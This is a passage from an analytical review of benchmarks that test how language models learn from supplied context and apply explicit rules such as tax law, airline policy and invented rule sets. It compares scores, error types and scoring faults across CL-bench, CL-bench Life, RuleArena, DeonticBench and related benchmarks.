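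Strict scoring is also harder to inflate with easy rubrics. The *Wingspan* rubrics on length and tone, for example, can raise the rubric pass rate, but under strict scoring they can't make up for an illegal move. If an expert splits one requirement into two rubrics, the rubric pass rate changes but the strict score doesn't.

On the other hand, strict scoring treats every rubric as essential. GPT-5.2's answer about the electron gave the right angle but scored no higher than a wrong angle or a blank answer would have. One mistaken rubric can also make a task nearly impossible. For example, one rubric requires historical background that is missing from the script of *Vortigern and Rowena*.

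The strict score also hides progress. When Jin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B revise its answers with their method, the number of missed rubrics fell from between four and eight to two or three on 160 tasks. None of these improvements affected the solving rate.

Strict scoring seems right for procedures and safety rules, but too harsh for a study plan or a summary. Experts could mark which rubrics an answer must meet to be usable, and the rest could earn partial credit. Neither benchmark does this, so the solving rate is best read alongside the rubric pass rate. The solving rate shows how often an answer needs no correction, and the rubric pass rate gives a rough idea of how much correction the other answers need.

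### The missing human baseline

Neither CL-bench nor *CL-bench Life* reports how many tasks people can solve. Dou and colleagues say suitable participants are hard to find because the experts who wrote the material would be biased, and other people may lack the background to understand it. They suggest testing newcomers to a field after giving them time to study the context.

GPT-5.1's solving rate of 23.7% means that it usually misses at least one of the experts' requirements, but without a human solving rate for comparison, we can't tell whether it does worse than a person would. Dou and colleagues call context learning an ability that people naturally have. That is plausible, but people also forget formatting rules and skip steps, especially when they have just read a long document for the first time. If a careful person had a 95% chance of meeting each rubric, independently of the others,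 they would solve only 43% of tasks with an average number of rubrics. With a 99% chance, they would solve 85%.

The missing baseline matters most for claims about how far models are from human ability, and for knowing how high a score is possible, since faulty rubrics and judge errors could keep even a perfect answerer well below 100%. It matters less for comparisons between models, or between the same model with and without the context, because these use the same rubrics and judge.

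To estimate that ceiling without recruiting anyone, the benchmark's makers could have the judge grade the "standard solutions" from the task sequences as if a model had written them. If the judge failed many of them, part of the apparent gap in ability would come from the grading.

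## How often do frontier models fail, and in what ways?

When Dou and colleagues released CL-bench in February 2026, the ten leading models they tested solved 17.2% of its tasks on average and failed about five in six. The table gives each model's average over three runs, and the last row averages the ten models.

| Model (developer) | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Empirical discovery |
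|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 17.8% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 17.6% | 18.7% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| HY 2.0 (Tencent) | 17.2% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
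| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 14.1% | 13.5% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 (ByteDance) | 13.4% | 13.7% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-5.1's first place is fairly clear, but the models in the middle of the table scored too closely to rank. The four models from GPT-5.2 to HY 2.0 lie within 0.9 percentage points of each other, and some of their scores varied by nearly that much between runs. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 but scored 5.6 points lower.

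Scores in the empirical category varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 4 points. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that models behave less consistently when they have to discover a pattern. But the category has only 199 tasks, and with a solving rate of about 12%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 199) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. The ten models averaged 1.8, so the small number of tasks may be the whole explanation.

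### Easy and hard material

Scores on CL-bench vary much more across its 18 subcategories than across its four categories. Every model solved over 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, and HY 2.0, an average model overall, solved 36.6%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalism, which belongs to the same category.

These tasks supply new or altered definitions instead of the familiar ones used in competition problems. A proof also fails if any step is wrong, whereas a question about a regulation may depend on a single provision. The published scores can't show how much each difference matters.

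Subject matter alone doesn't explain the differences. The models did much worse on legal advice, which is in the domain knowledge category, than on legal and regulatory rules, with a gap of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Dou and colleagues attribute this to how the knowledge is organized. A regulation resembles a reference manual, so the model has to find the right provision and apply it. To give legal advice, it has to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and argue to a conclusion.

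Some of the high scores seem to come from easier questions. The task about Ontario's elevator regulation, for example, mainly asked for a corporation's name.

### Is it harder to discover a rule than to apply one?

All ten models did worst on empirical discovery and simulation, where they averaged about 12%, roughly 6 points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the difference between deduction and induction. The context states the rule in the other three categories, but here the model has to infer it from data or work inside a simulated environment.

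Induction involves more steps. The model must propose possible laws, compare each with the data, reject those that fit only part of it, and apply the one that remains. An early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because no sentence in the context contradicts a wrong law. These tasks have the fewest rubrics on average (13.7, compared with 20.1 for procedures), which should have made them easier to pass under strict scoring.

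However, the subcategory scores don't fit this explanation well. Experimental data tasks should require the most induction in the benchmark, yet GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of them, well above its overall score. Claude Opus 4.5 (26.9%) and GPT-5.2 (22.2%) also beat their overall scores. The low scores came from the other two subcategories. On observational data, GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of tasks and most models solved less than 12%. In simulated environments, most solved less than 11%.

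Neither of these necessarily involves discovering a law. The electron task, for example, counts as observational data but needed only a textbook formula. In a task that did involve finding a pattern, Doubao 1.6 identified the constants but left out required variants and broke the list-formatting rules. The category is clearly hard, but the scores are weak evidence that induction is the reason.

### Ignored, misused or badly formatted

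Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers into four types of error. *CL-bench Life* uses the same types and defines them. The table shows the lowest and highest share of failures among the ten models on each benchmark.

| Error type | What it covers | CL-bench | *CL-bench Life* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignored | The answer leaves out a relevant fact or constraint entirely | 55–66% | 35–45% |
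| Context misused | The answer uses the context but misreads it or combines it wrongly | 60–66% | 76–84% |
| Format error | The answer breaks a rule about its form, whatever its content | 33–46% | 11–16% |
| Refusal | The model declines, or wrongly claims that it lacks information | 0.3–3.3% | 0.8–2.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain several types of error. For GPT-5.1 on CL-bench they total 153.5%, or about 1.5 error types per failed answer. GPT-5.1 ignored the context in 55.3% of its failed answers and misused it in 61.5%, so it did both in at least 16.8%. Each task has 16 or 17 rubrics, so an answer can easily omit a fact, make a calculation error and put the result in the wrong format.

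The first two types are also hard to tell apart. When GPT-5.2 told the law student to take 18 credits instead of 17, the error could fairly be described as ignoring the 15 credits already taken or as misusing the yearly limit. An omission also doesn't prove that the model overlooked the rule, as the failures in *ICLWorld* showed. The 55–66% is therefore the share of failures with something missing from the answer, and the share in which the model failed to notice it is probably lower.

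Format errors were common even in strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 came second overall, but 40.3% of its failures included a format error. Dou and colleagues don't report how many answers failed on format alone.

Refusals were rare, and the reason given was usually that the context didn't contain enough information. Dou and colleagues count these refusals as failures of comprehension because they consider every context complete. The elevator task is an exception, since its context lacked the requested name.

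### What changes in stronger models

On CL-bench, models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context in a smaller share of their failures. This share was 66.3% for Doubao 1.6 and 55.3% for GPT-5.1, and its correlation with the solving rate across the ten models is about −0.85. The share of failures in which models misused the context is almost unrelated to the solving rate, with a correlation of about 0.17.

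One reason may be that a model can only misuse a fact that it uses. For example, a weak model might leave out the yearly credit limit, while a somewhat better one includes it but gets the subtraction wrong. Better attention to the context would then reduce omissions but increase misuse.

The other reason is arithmetic. These are shares of failures, and stronger models have fewer failures. As a share of all tasks, misuse does fall:

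Doubao 1.6: 63.0% × 86.6% = 55%

GPT-5.1: 61.5% × 76.3% = 47%

GPT-5.1 ignores context on 42% of all tasks, compared with 57% for Doubao 1.6. It also misuses context less often, but misuse falls more slowly than ignoring does, at about the same rate as failures overall.

The pattern also does not hold on *CL-bench Life*, where misuse falls at least as clearly as ignoring does as models solve more tasks. The correlation with the solving rate is about −0.40 for ignoring and −0.57 for misuse. Each benchmark covers only ten models, which is too few to support a rule about how models improve.

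### Messy everyday records

*CL-bench Life* tested ten mostly newer models in April 2026, again with three runs each. They solved 13.8% of the tasks on average.

| Model (developer) | All tasks | Communication | Notes and revisions | Activity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 19.3% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 17.0% | 21.7% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 16.9% | 18.8% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
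| Hy3 preview (Tencent) | 15.7% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.5% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 13.2% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 12.4% | 13.1% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 11.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 9.5% | 12.3% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 6.3% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
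| Mean | 13.8% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 13.1% |

Personal tracking data, such as fitness and health logs, was by far the hardest material. The ten models averaged 6.5% on it, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 10.4%. Game logs also record behavior, but the models averaged about 20% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.1%. Games have fixed rules and labeled events, whereas a training diary may show a slow recovery from an injury without any entry mentioning it, so the model has to infer the recovery from many small changes over months. Each of the nine subcategories has only 45 tasks, so one task is worth 2.2 percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

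In most failures, the model misused the supplied context. In one task, the user supplied four months of bank statements and asked for the largest recurring drain on the account. GPT-5.4 correctly named convenience stores, but it got the monthly totals wrong, misclassified cash withdrawals and added speculation that the statements didn't support. In another task, a model read the whole history of a dispute between a landlord and a tenant but failed to weigh the earlier evidence properly against the later evidence.

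CL-bench and CL-bench Life both tested DeepSeek V3.2, so its errors can be compared across the two. Of its failures, 66.1% involved ignored context on CL-bench, compared with 39.1% on CL-bench Life. The share involving misused context rose from 60.0% to 83.1%, and the share involving format errors fell from 38.4% to 15.3%. Because the model is the same, much of the difference in error types seems to come from the material in each benchmark. Format errors probably fell because the everyday records in CL-bench Life come with fewer strict output rules than CL-bench's system prompts.

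### Who said what in a group chat

Group conversations and meetings were the easiest of the nine subcategories, with an average of about 22%, but they produced errors of their own. *CL-bench Life* distinguishes four:

- giving a statement to the wrong speaker
- failing to see that two names belong to one person
- mistaking who has authority or responsibility
- relying on information that someone later corrected

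Mistakes about authority were the most common. In one case, Alice, Brenda and Clara share a Slack channel where they answer questions about recipes and gardening. Alice created the channel and set its working rules, but Clara makes the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the senior member and Clara for a subordinate, and then got the rest of the reporting lines wrong.

The chat doesn't state who is in charge, so a reader has to infer it from who defers to whom, and the person who writes the rules is a reasonable first guess. Models also frequently attributed statements to the wrong speaker, particularly Hy3 preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were less often confused by aliases or outdated information, which is a little surprising in chats where plans keep changing.

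### Does length explain the failures?

On CL-bench, every model did worse as the context got longer. Most solved roughly 25–35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of those tasks.

In the main text, Dou and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by over 20 points between contexts of "0-15K" and "120K+", without giving a unit. These lengths can't be right if they refer to tokens, because the longest input in the benchmark has 65,000 tokens. They probably count characters. English text has about four characters per token, so 15,000 characters is about 3,750 tokens and 120,000 is about 30,000. That roughly matches the appendix, where the first group is 0–4K tokens and the last is 32K and above.

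*CL-bench Life* shows no overall decline in scores as contexts get longer when models reason before answering. GPT-5.4 had its best result, 23.1%, on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, and Qwen 3.5 Plus also peaked in the longest group, at 16.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell at middle lengths and then recovered. Without reasoning, several models did worse on longer contexts.

In October, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ask Before You Answer* that context length had a small effect on scores on the same benchmark. They tested four models, comparing direct answering with four methods meant to improve it. The rubric pass rate fell by 1.1 to 4.3 points from the shortest quarter of contexts to the longest, depending on the method.

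The two benchmarks conflict less than these results suggest, because they cover different context lengths. The shortest context in *CL-bench Life* has 5,400 tokens, which is longer than the contexts on which models did best in CL-bench. The type of material in *CL-bench Life* also varies with length. Chats and notes stop at about 35,000 tokens, so nearly all the longer contexts are activity records, including the game logs that models handle fairly well.

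Length probably also means different things in the two benchmarks. A longer rulebook usually contains more rules that can affect the answer, while a longer activity log may only contain more entries of the same type. Length is also confounded with category in CL-bench, where the hardest category has the longest inputs on average. Scores by length within each category would help separate the effects of length and category.

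### Newer scores on CL-bench

According to Tencent Hunyuan's code repository, *CL-bench*, developers can add new models to the benchmark's leaderboard by running the published scripts and submitting the graded answers, which the benchmark's makers then verify. Epoch AI takes its figures from this leaderboard, so its page isn't an independent check.

On May 24, 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, reported that GPT-5.4 had taken first place with 27.9%. GPT-5.1 scored 4.2 points lower in February, but it ran on high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 on extra-high, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 36 entries at 20.8%, 5 points above Gemini 3 Pro's February score. LLM Stats' undated *CL-bench* page lists only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%.

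These are real improvements, but the leading model in May still failed 72% of the tasks. Some of the gain may come from exposure to the published tasks.

Tencent built both benchmarks from its "own business scenarios", according to the model card for Tencent Hunyuan's *Hy3 preview*, and uses them to promote the model. Its training data may therefore resemble the tasks more than a competitor's would. Any advantage doesn't look large, since HY 2.0 came sixth on CL-bench and Hy3 preview fourth on *CL-bench Life*.

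### Newer scores on CL-bench Life

The highest direct-answer score on *CL-bench Life* is also GPT-5.4's. It solved about 22% of the tasks in April 2026 when set to extra-high effort. In October, Qi and colleagues published results for four other models on high effort:

| Model (developer) | Tasks solved | Rubrics met |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 19.0% | 74.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 17.5% | 74.0% |
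| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 12.1% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 9.9% | 64.0% |
| Mean | 14.6% | 69.9% |

Some models still improved on their predecessors, although the mean is close to April's 13.8%. Kimi K3 scored 5.8 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4.7 scored 5.6 points higher than Grok 4.20. The group is a poor guide to the best scores possible in October because it doesn't include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or any model from Anthropic or Google.

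Small differences from the April figures don't mean much either. Qi and colleagues report one run per model, so a score near 19% has a margin of error of almost ±4 points. They also had to replace the first sentence of the judge's prompt because the provider's system rejected it as a policy violation.

In one example, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with algebraic notation, the standard shorthand for moves. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in algebraic notation.

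Qi and colleagues argue that this type of failure is typical. They call a rubric implicit if fewer than 60% of its content words appear in the final request, and 82% of the rubrics they could classify are implicit. The four models met 67.4% of the implicit rubrics and 81.1% of the rest. But if a user asks who organized a dinner, a rubric requiring the organizer's name can also count as implicit, because the name isn't in the question. The gap therefore includes both failures to remember what the user wanted and ordinary failures to find the answer.

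## How well do models apply explicit rules, statutes and tax law?

CL-bench needs a judge model even for its rule-system tasks. Several other benchmarks use only rules as context. Most of their questions have a definite answer, such as a baggage fee, a tax bill or a yes-or-no ruling, so a program can check the answer against a key.

*RuleArena*, an early example by Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), has 816 problems on 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, US tax instructions and the player-trading rules of the National Basketball Association (NBA). *DeonticBench*, by Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), a different team from CL-bench's, reuses the airline problems and adds US tax, housing and immigration cases, for a total of 6,232 tasks. ("Deontic" means about obligations, permissions and prohibitions.) For *TaxReasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues had experts write 940 questions on Chinese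 tax law, which changes often.

Two benchmarks from August 2026 use rules that exist nowhere else. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took simple rules from real documents and made them more complicated. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated 4.94 million deliberately odd rules for its benchmark, RuleWorld.

| Benchmark | Source of the rules | Required output | Grading | Best result in its paper |
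|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena | Airline, NBA and US tax rules | A sum of money, or whether a deal is legal | Key from a script (airline, tax) or from annotators (NBA) | 72%, 28% and 19% on easy, medium and hard tax problems |
| DeonticBench | US tax, housing and immigration law, airline policy | A sum of money or a two-way ruling | Key, within $1 for sums | 45.8% on hard tax sums, 46.8 macro-F1 on hard housing questions |
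| TaxReasoning | 90 Chinese tax documents | A number | Key, within 0.2% | 64.1% with the right documents supplied |
| RuleWeaver | Government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, then altered | An answer that cites its rules | Judge model with a 100-point rubric | 53.8 and 50.3 points in two settings |
| RuleWorld | Generated by a program | A short list of answers | Key, with credit for each correct item | 77.6% with 1,000 rules in the prompt |

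### One missed rule is enough

In one RuleArena problem, a passenger checks a bag that measures 64 inches in total and weighs 98 pounds. The overweight fee is $200 and the oversize fee is $30. Under the policy, only the higher fee applies, so the correct charge is $200. A model found both fees but missed this rule, and it correctly added them to get $230.

Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the necessary rules a model used, and what share of those it applied correctly. On the hardest tax problems, OpenAI's o1-preview used 97.6% of the rules and applied 91.4% correctly, yet only 19% of its final answers were right. If a tax return takes 20 rules and mistakes are independent, that is about what one would expect:

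0.914^20 = 0.17

The same arithmetic lowers scores under CL-bench's strict rubrics. The result is hard to call unfair for tax calculations, because one wrong line usually makes the whole bill wrong.

Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in some cases, such as the overweight fee, and made the most calculation errors on rules that combine earlier results. The NBA problems were also difficult because many of the rules look alike. In one, the model applied the exception for teams above the league's salary cap to a team below it, which allowed a first-year salary of up to $12.8 million instead of $8.0 million.

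The o1-preview results are from 2024, and newer models do much better. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) ran three models on the same 300 tax problems in November 2026. Graded against the original answer key, GPT-6-Luna solved 80%, about twice o1-preview's average of 40%.

### When an exception overrides a rule

Yu, Li and colleagues give a refund policy with three rules:

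- Customers can get a refund within 7 days.
- Opened items can't be refunded.
- Defective items can still be refunded.

Suppose a customer returns opened, defective headphones on day 5. The first rule allows the refund, the second forbids it, and the third allows it again, so a model that stops at the second rule wrongly refuses the refund.

If the customer comes back on day 10 instead, the answer is unclear, because the third rule may lift only the ban on opened items or may also lift the 7-day limit. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question has to avoid such cases or add a sentence that settles them.

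RuleWeaver produces rules like these by starting from an IF-THEN rule with one condition and one outcome, then altering it in five rounds. The earlier rounds add a condition, make the rule more abstract or reverse part of it. The last round can add an exception, a conflict or a priority that nothing may override. In each of the 96 scenarios, the model has to pick the five such rules it needs from 200 in the prompt.

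GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 53.8 out of 100, when all five rules came from the same type of document. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 50.3 when the rules came from different types. Yu, Li and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

Exceptions were the hardest type of alteration. Across the 11 models, 34.6% of exceptions were in rules that the model applied correctly, compared with 42.7% of conflicts. The difference is modest, and each rule contains several alterations, so a model may fail a rule with an exception for another reason. Scores varied much more with the length of the reasoning, averaging 68.1 on scenarios whose longest chain had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four.

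### Finding a rule and applying it

A shared pool of rules makes it possible to separate two causes of failure. Every question draws on the same large collection, but only a few of the rules matter to it. The tester runs the model once with the whole pool and once with only the relevant rules:

loss from finding = score with relevant rules only − score with the whole pool

loss from applying = 100% − score with relevant rules only

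RuleWorld suits this test because nobody could guess its rules. For example, if A chases B, B will enter a bridge, and a tiny cat has four strong horns. Some questions need one rule, and others combine up to eight rules in separate sub-questions. The hardest questions require a chain of up to four steps. In one such chain, an action moves an animal somewhere, the place changes the animal's mood, and the new mood makes it lose a body part.

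Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1. Given only the relevant rules, the models scored between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in English or logical notation. Given 1,000 rules, they scored between 46% and 67%, calculated from the published scores with the same weighting. Finding the relevant rules was therefore a substantial part of the difficulty, but the models also made mistakes when given only those rules.

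Stronger models did well with 1,000 rules until they had to chain them. These are averages over the English and logical versions:

| Model | One rule | Several independent rules | Chained rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0% | 88.5% | 41.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a question with several independent parts earns credit for each correct part, while one mistake in a chain usually makes the final answer wrong. Accumulated errors explain some of the rest. If GPT-5.5 applied each rule correctly 89% of the time, it would complete 0.89^4 = 63% of chains with four rules. Its actual score was lower, even though some chains had only two steps. However, a single step can require more than one rule.

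Chains of rules also make it harder to distinguish errors in finding rules from errors in applying them. A model that gets the first step wrong lacks the information it needs to identify the next rule, so a mistake in applying one rule looks like a failure to find another.

In RuleWeaver, where the rules are longer and more complicated, the balance between errors in finding rules and errors in applying them was different. MiniMax M2.7 scored 25.4 when given 200 rules and 40.5 when given only the five relevant ones. It lost about 15 points because it had to find the relevant rules, and nearly 60 because of errors in applying them and combining the results.

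RuleWeaver also counts how many of the five relevant rules an answer cites. Answers that cited all five were no more likely to reach the right conclusion. About 66% of them had a wrong or inconsistent final answer, compared with 64% of all answers. One reason may be that a model can cite more of the relevant rules by citing more rules overall. Kimi K2.6 found the largest share of the relevant rules (72.9%) when the rules came from one type of document, but it misapplied many of the rules it cited and scored only 32.5.

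### Tax law with and without the documents

TaxReasoning makes a similar comparison with real law. Hu and colleagues tested models with no documents, with five documents returned by a search, and with the documents that experts had marked as relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.4%, 57.2% and 64.1% respectively. Better search would have raised its score by only about 7 points, and the model still failed 36% of the questions when given the right documents. Some of those failures may also have come from not finding the right clauses, since the model had to pick out about three per question from whole documents.

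The documents helped weaker models very little. GPT-4o scored 12.8% without them and 14.8% with the right ones. Without documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 42.2%. In a sample of 50 of its failures, 14 involved invented or outdated law. In one example, it relied on an older regulation and applied a tax break to only the first ¥1 million of a business's income, although the limit had since risen to ¥2 million.

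Unlike CL-bench, TaxReasoning has a human baseline. Two accountants averaged 61% without reference material, and two other experts averaged 82% with it. All four answered the same 50 questions, so the figures are rough. The best model scored 18 points below the experts, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have closed since.

### Translating rules into code

DeonticBench offers models a second way to answer. Instead of reasoning in ordinary language, the model can translate the rules and the facts into Prolog, a programming language built for logic. A separate program then runs the code and works out what follows. The refund policy might look like this:

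```
refund(X) :- within_7_days(X), \+ opened(X).
refund(X) :- within_7_days(X), defective(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and "\\+" means "not". An item qualifies if the customer returns it within 7 days and it is either unopened or defective. The second line applies the time limit to defective items too, so a defective item returned on day 10 doesn't qualify. Anyone who reads the policy differently can see that choice and change it, which is harder with a paragraph of reasoning.

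The translation can still go wrong. Prolog's "not" treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it, so if the model omits the fact that the headphones were opened, the program will grant a refund even if they work perfectly.

Dou, Brena and colleagues tested three methods on difficult subsets of the tasks: direct answers, Prolog without examples, and Prolog with worked examples. The table shows the best score by any off-the-shelf model for each method. It omits a smaller model that the team trained on such tasks, which scored slightly higher in two places. SARA is an existing set of US tax cases. In its "binary" tasks, the model must decide whether a claim follows from the law.

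| Hard subset | Tasks | Measure | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA Numeric | 35 | Accuracy | 41.2% | 45.8% | 33.1% |
| Airline | 80 | Accuracy | 47.0% | 40.2% | 95.5% |
| SARA Binary | 30 | Macro-F1 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Immigration | 28 | Macro-F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Housing | 78 | Macro-F1 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower best scores, 44.4% for SARA Numeric and 46.6 for Housing. SARA Numeric has only 35 tasks, so its scores have margins of error of about 15 points, and Prolog's small lead on it is weak evidence that Prolog does better.

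The airline result is much clearer, but the worked examples probably account for much of it. Every airline problem uses the same baggage policy, so an example can already contain much of the code the model needs.

Direct answers were nearly always usable but were wrong more often than Prolog's. Prolog produced more outputs that couldn't be scored, usually because the code didn't run, but in most of its failures the code ran and gave the wrong answer. For a tax office, a crash may be better than a wrong figure, because staff would know to check the result.

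Because the code is explicit, Dou, Brena and colleagues could also identify the errors in tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. Wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status for a taxpayer, were the most common error in SARA Numeric. Calculation errors dominated in the airline problems, and wrong rules accounted for over 90% of the housing failures.

Models score lower on the hard subsets than they would on the full benchmark. Dou, Brena and colleagues had three models attempt every task twice in Prolog, kept tasks with at least one failure as candidates, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. This selection also disadvantages Prolog in the comparison.

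The housing scores are suspicious for another reason. Macro-F1 calculates a score for "yes" and one for "no" and averages them:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

Random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common, and somewhat less otherwise. GPT-5.2 scored 17.4 when it answered directly, and the best off-the-shelf model reached only 32.1. Models that found the law difficult should do about as well as guessing, so results this low suggest that they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the supplied statutes may not settle the question. The hard housing tasks come with much less statute text than the rest, an average of 588 tokens compared with 2,219, which is consistent with the statutes being insufficient.

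Code helped less in TaxReasoning. Without any documents, most models did worse when asked to write Python than when they reasoned in words. Only 2 of the 50 DeepSeek-R1 failures came from arithmetic, so exact calculation could have fixed few of them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) recommends that models translate tax law into code and that a logic program do the checking. The older GPT-4o could help with the translation but struggled to find a contradiction in the law without an expert's guidance.

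### Exact answers and rubrics

Checking a number is cheaper than grading with a rubric and needs no judge model, but the answer key and the program that compares answers with it both have to be right. Xiao and Cai examined nine benchmarks of this type and found faults in both the answer keys and the comparison programs.

On one line of a tax form in RuleArena, a negative result should be entered as zero. The script that produced the answer key left negative results unchanged. In one case it kept −$1,090, which turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key and raised GPT-6-Luna's score from 241 to 261, or 87%. The models had often applied the line correctly on the affected problems.

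The worked example in the TaxReasoning paper also contains a mistake. In the question, a taxpayer gets ¥10,000 in disability relief, but the solution uses ¥6,000 in one step and ¥10,000 in another. Using ¥10,000 throughout gives a total reduction of ¥323,083 instead of the paper's ¥324,750. The two differ by 0.5%, so if the benchmark contains the question in this form, the right answer would fall outside its 0.2% tolerance and be marked wrong.

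Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct final answer. In a SARA case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them. DeonticBench's reference program counts Bob twice and Alice not at all, which still comes to $4,000. The program passed because the benchmark's automatic check tested whether it ran and gave the expected answer. Someone who reused it for a taxpayer without dependents could get the wrong tax.

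RuleWeaver's rubric is meant to catch this kind of error. It awards 18 of its 100 points for following the expected chain of dependencies between rules and 12 for the final answer. The models earned 14% of the points for the chain and about 36% of those for the final answer. They earned over 80% of the points for citing rules in the right format and for not bringing in outside facts, so formatting doesn't explain the low total.

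However, the rubric may penalize valid reasoning that differs from the reference chain, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote. The judge model is also less reliable than a person. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores, while human graders correlated with each other at 0.94 or higher. Checking exact answers is better when the rules determine a single result, but a rubric is more useful for finding out why a model failed.

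Accuracy also depends on how clear the facts are. Xiao and Cai rewrote 69 bankruptcy problems from the OpenExempt benchmark so that the facts led to a single answer. GPT-6-Luna, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B each solved all 69. When the prompt also included the original benchmark's intermediate amounts, many of which didn't fit the clarified facts, Haiku 5.5 solved only 50.

The largest scoring fault was in LegalBench, an older collection of legal tests that includes 96 SARA tax calculations. Its scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. It also rejected every whole-number answer when the correct tax was zero. Fixing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 correct answers to between 87 and 91.

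The best score on SARA tax calculations is 95% in LegalBench but 46% in DeonticBench. LegalBench accepts answers within about 10% of the right amount, while DeonticBench allows an error of $1. The DeonticBench figure also covers only 35 cases chosen for their difficulty, and it comes from older models.

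## What do models do when the context contradicts what they know?

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example of a knowledge conflict, in which the statement "The capital of France is London" is followed by a question about France's capital.

To create a conflict, a tester first asks a question without context and records the model's answer, then supplies a passage that supports a different answer and asks again. Some testers skip the first step and contradict facts that nearly every model has learned. CL-bench also creates conflicts by altering events and definitions, but it doesn't first check how each model answers without the context.

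A fair comparison also needs passages of equal difficulty. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks that compared invented documents with unrelated factual ones, or that rewrote passages in ways that could change where the evidence appeared. It puts real and invented facts into the same templates, so the structure and questions match. Models still did worse on the invented versions.

### FaithEval

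An early benchmark of such cases comes from Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*. It has about 4,900 items with three kinds of faulty context:

| Context | Items | The fault | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The passage lacks the fact that the question needs | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Two passages support different answers | "conflict" |
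| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The passage supports a false answer to a school science question | The false answer |

In one unanswerable item, the passage compares groups of Dallas commuters in 2015, but the question is about 2009. The 18 models were told to answer "unknown" in such cases, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only 62% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages but recognized only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones.

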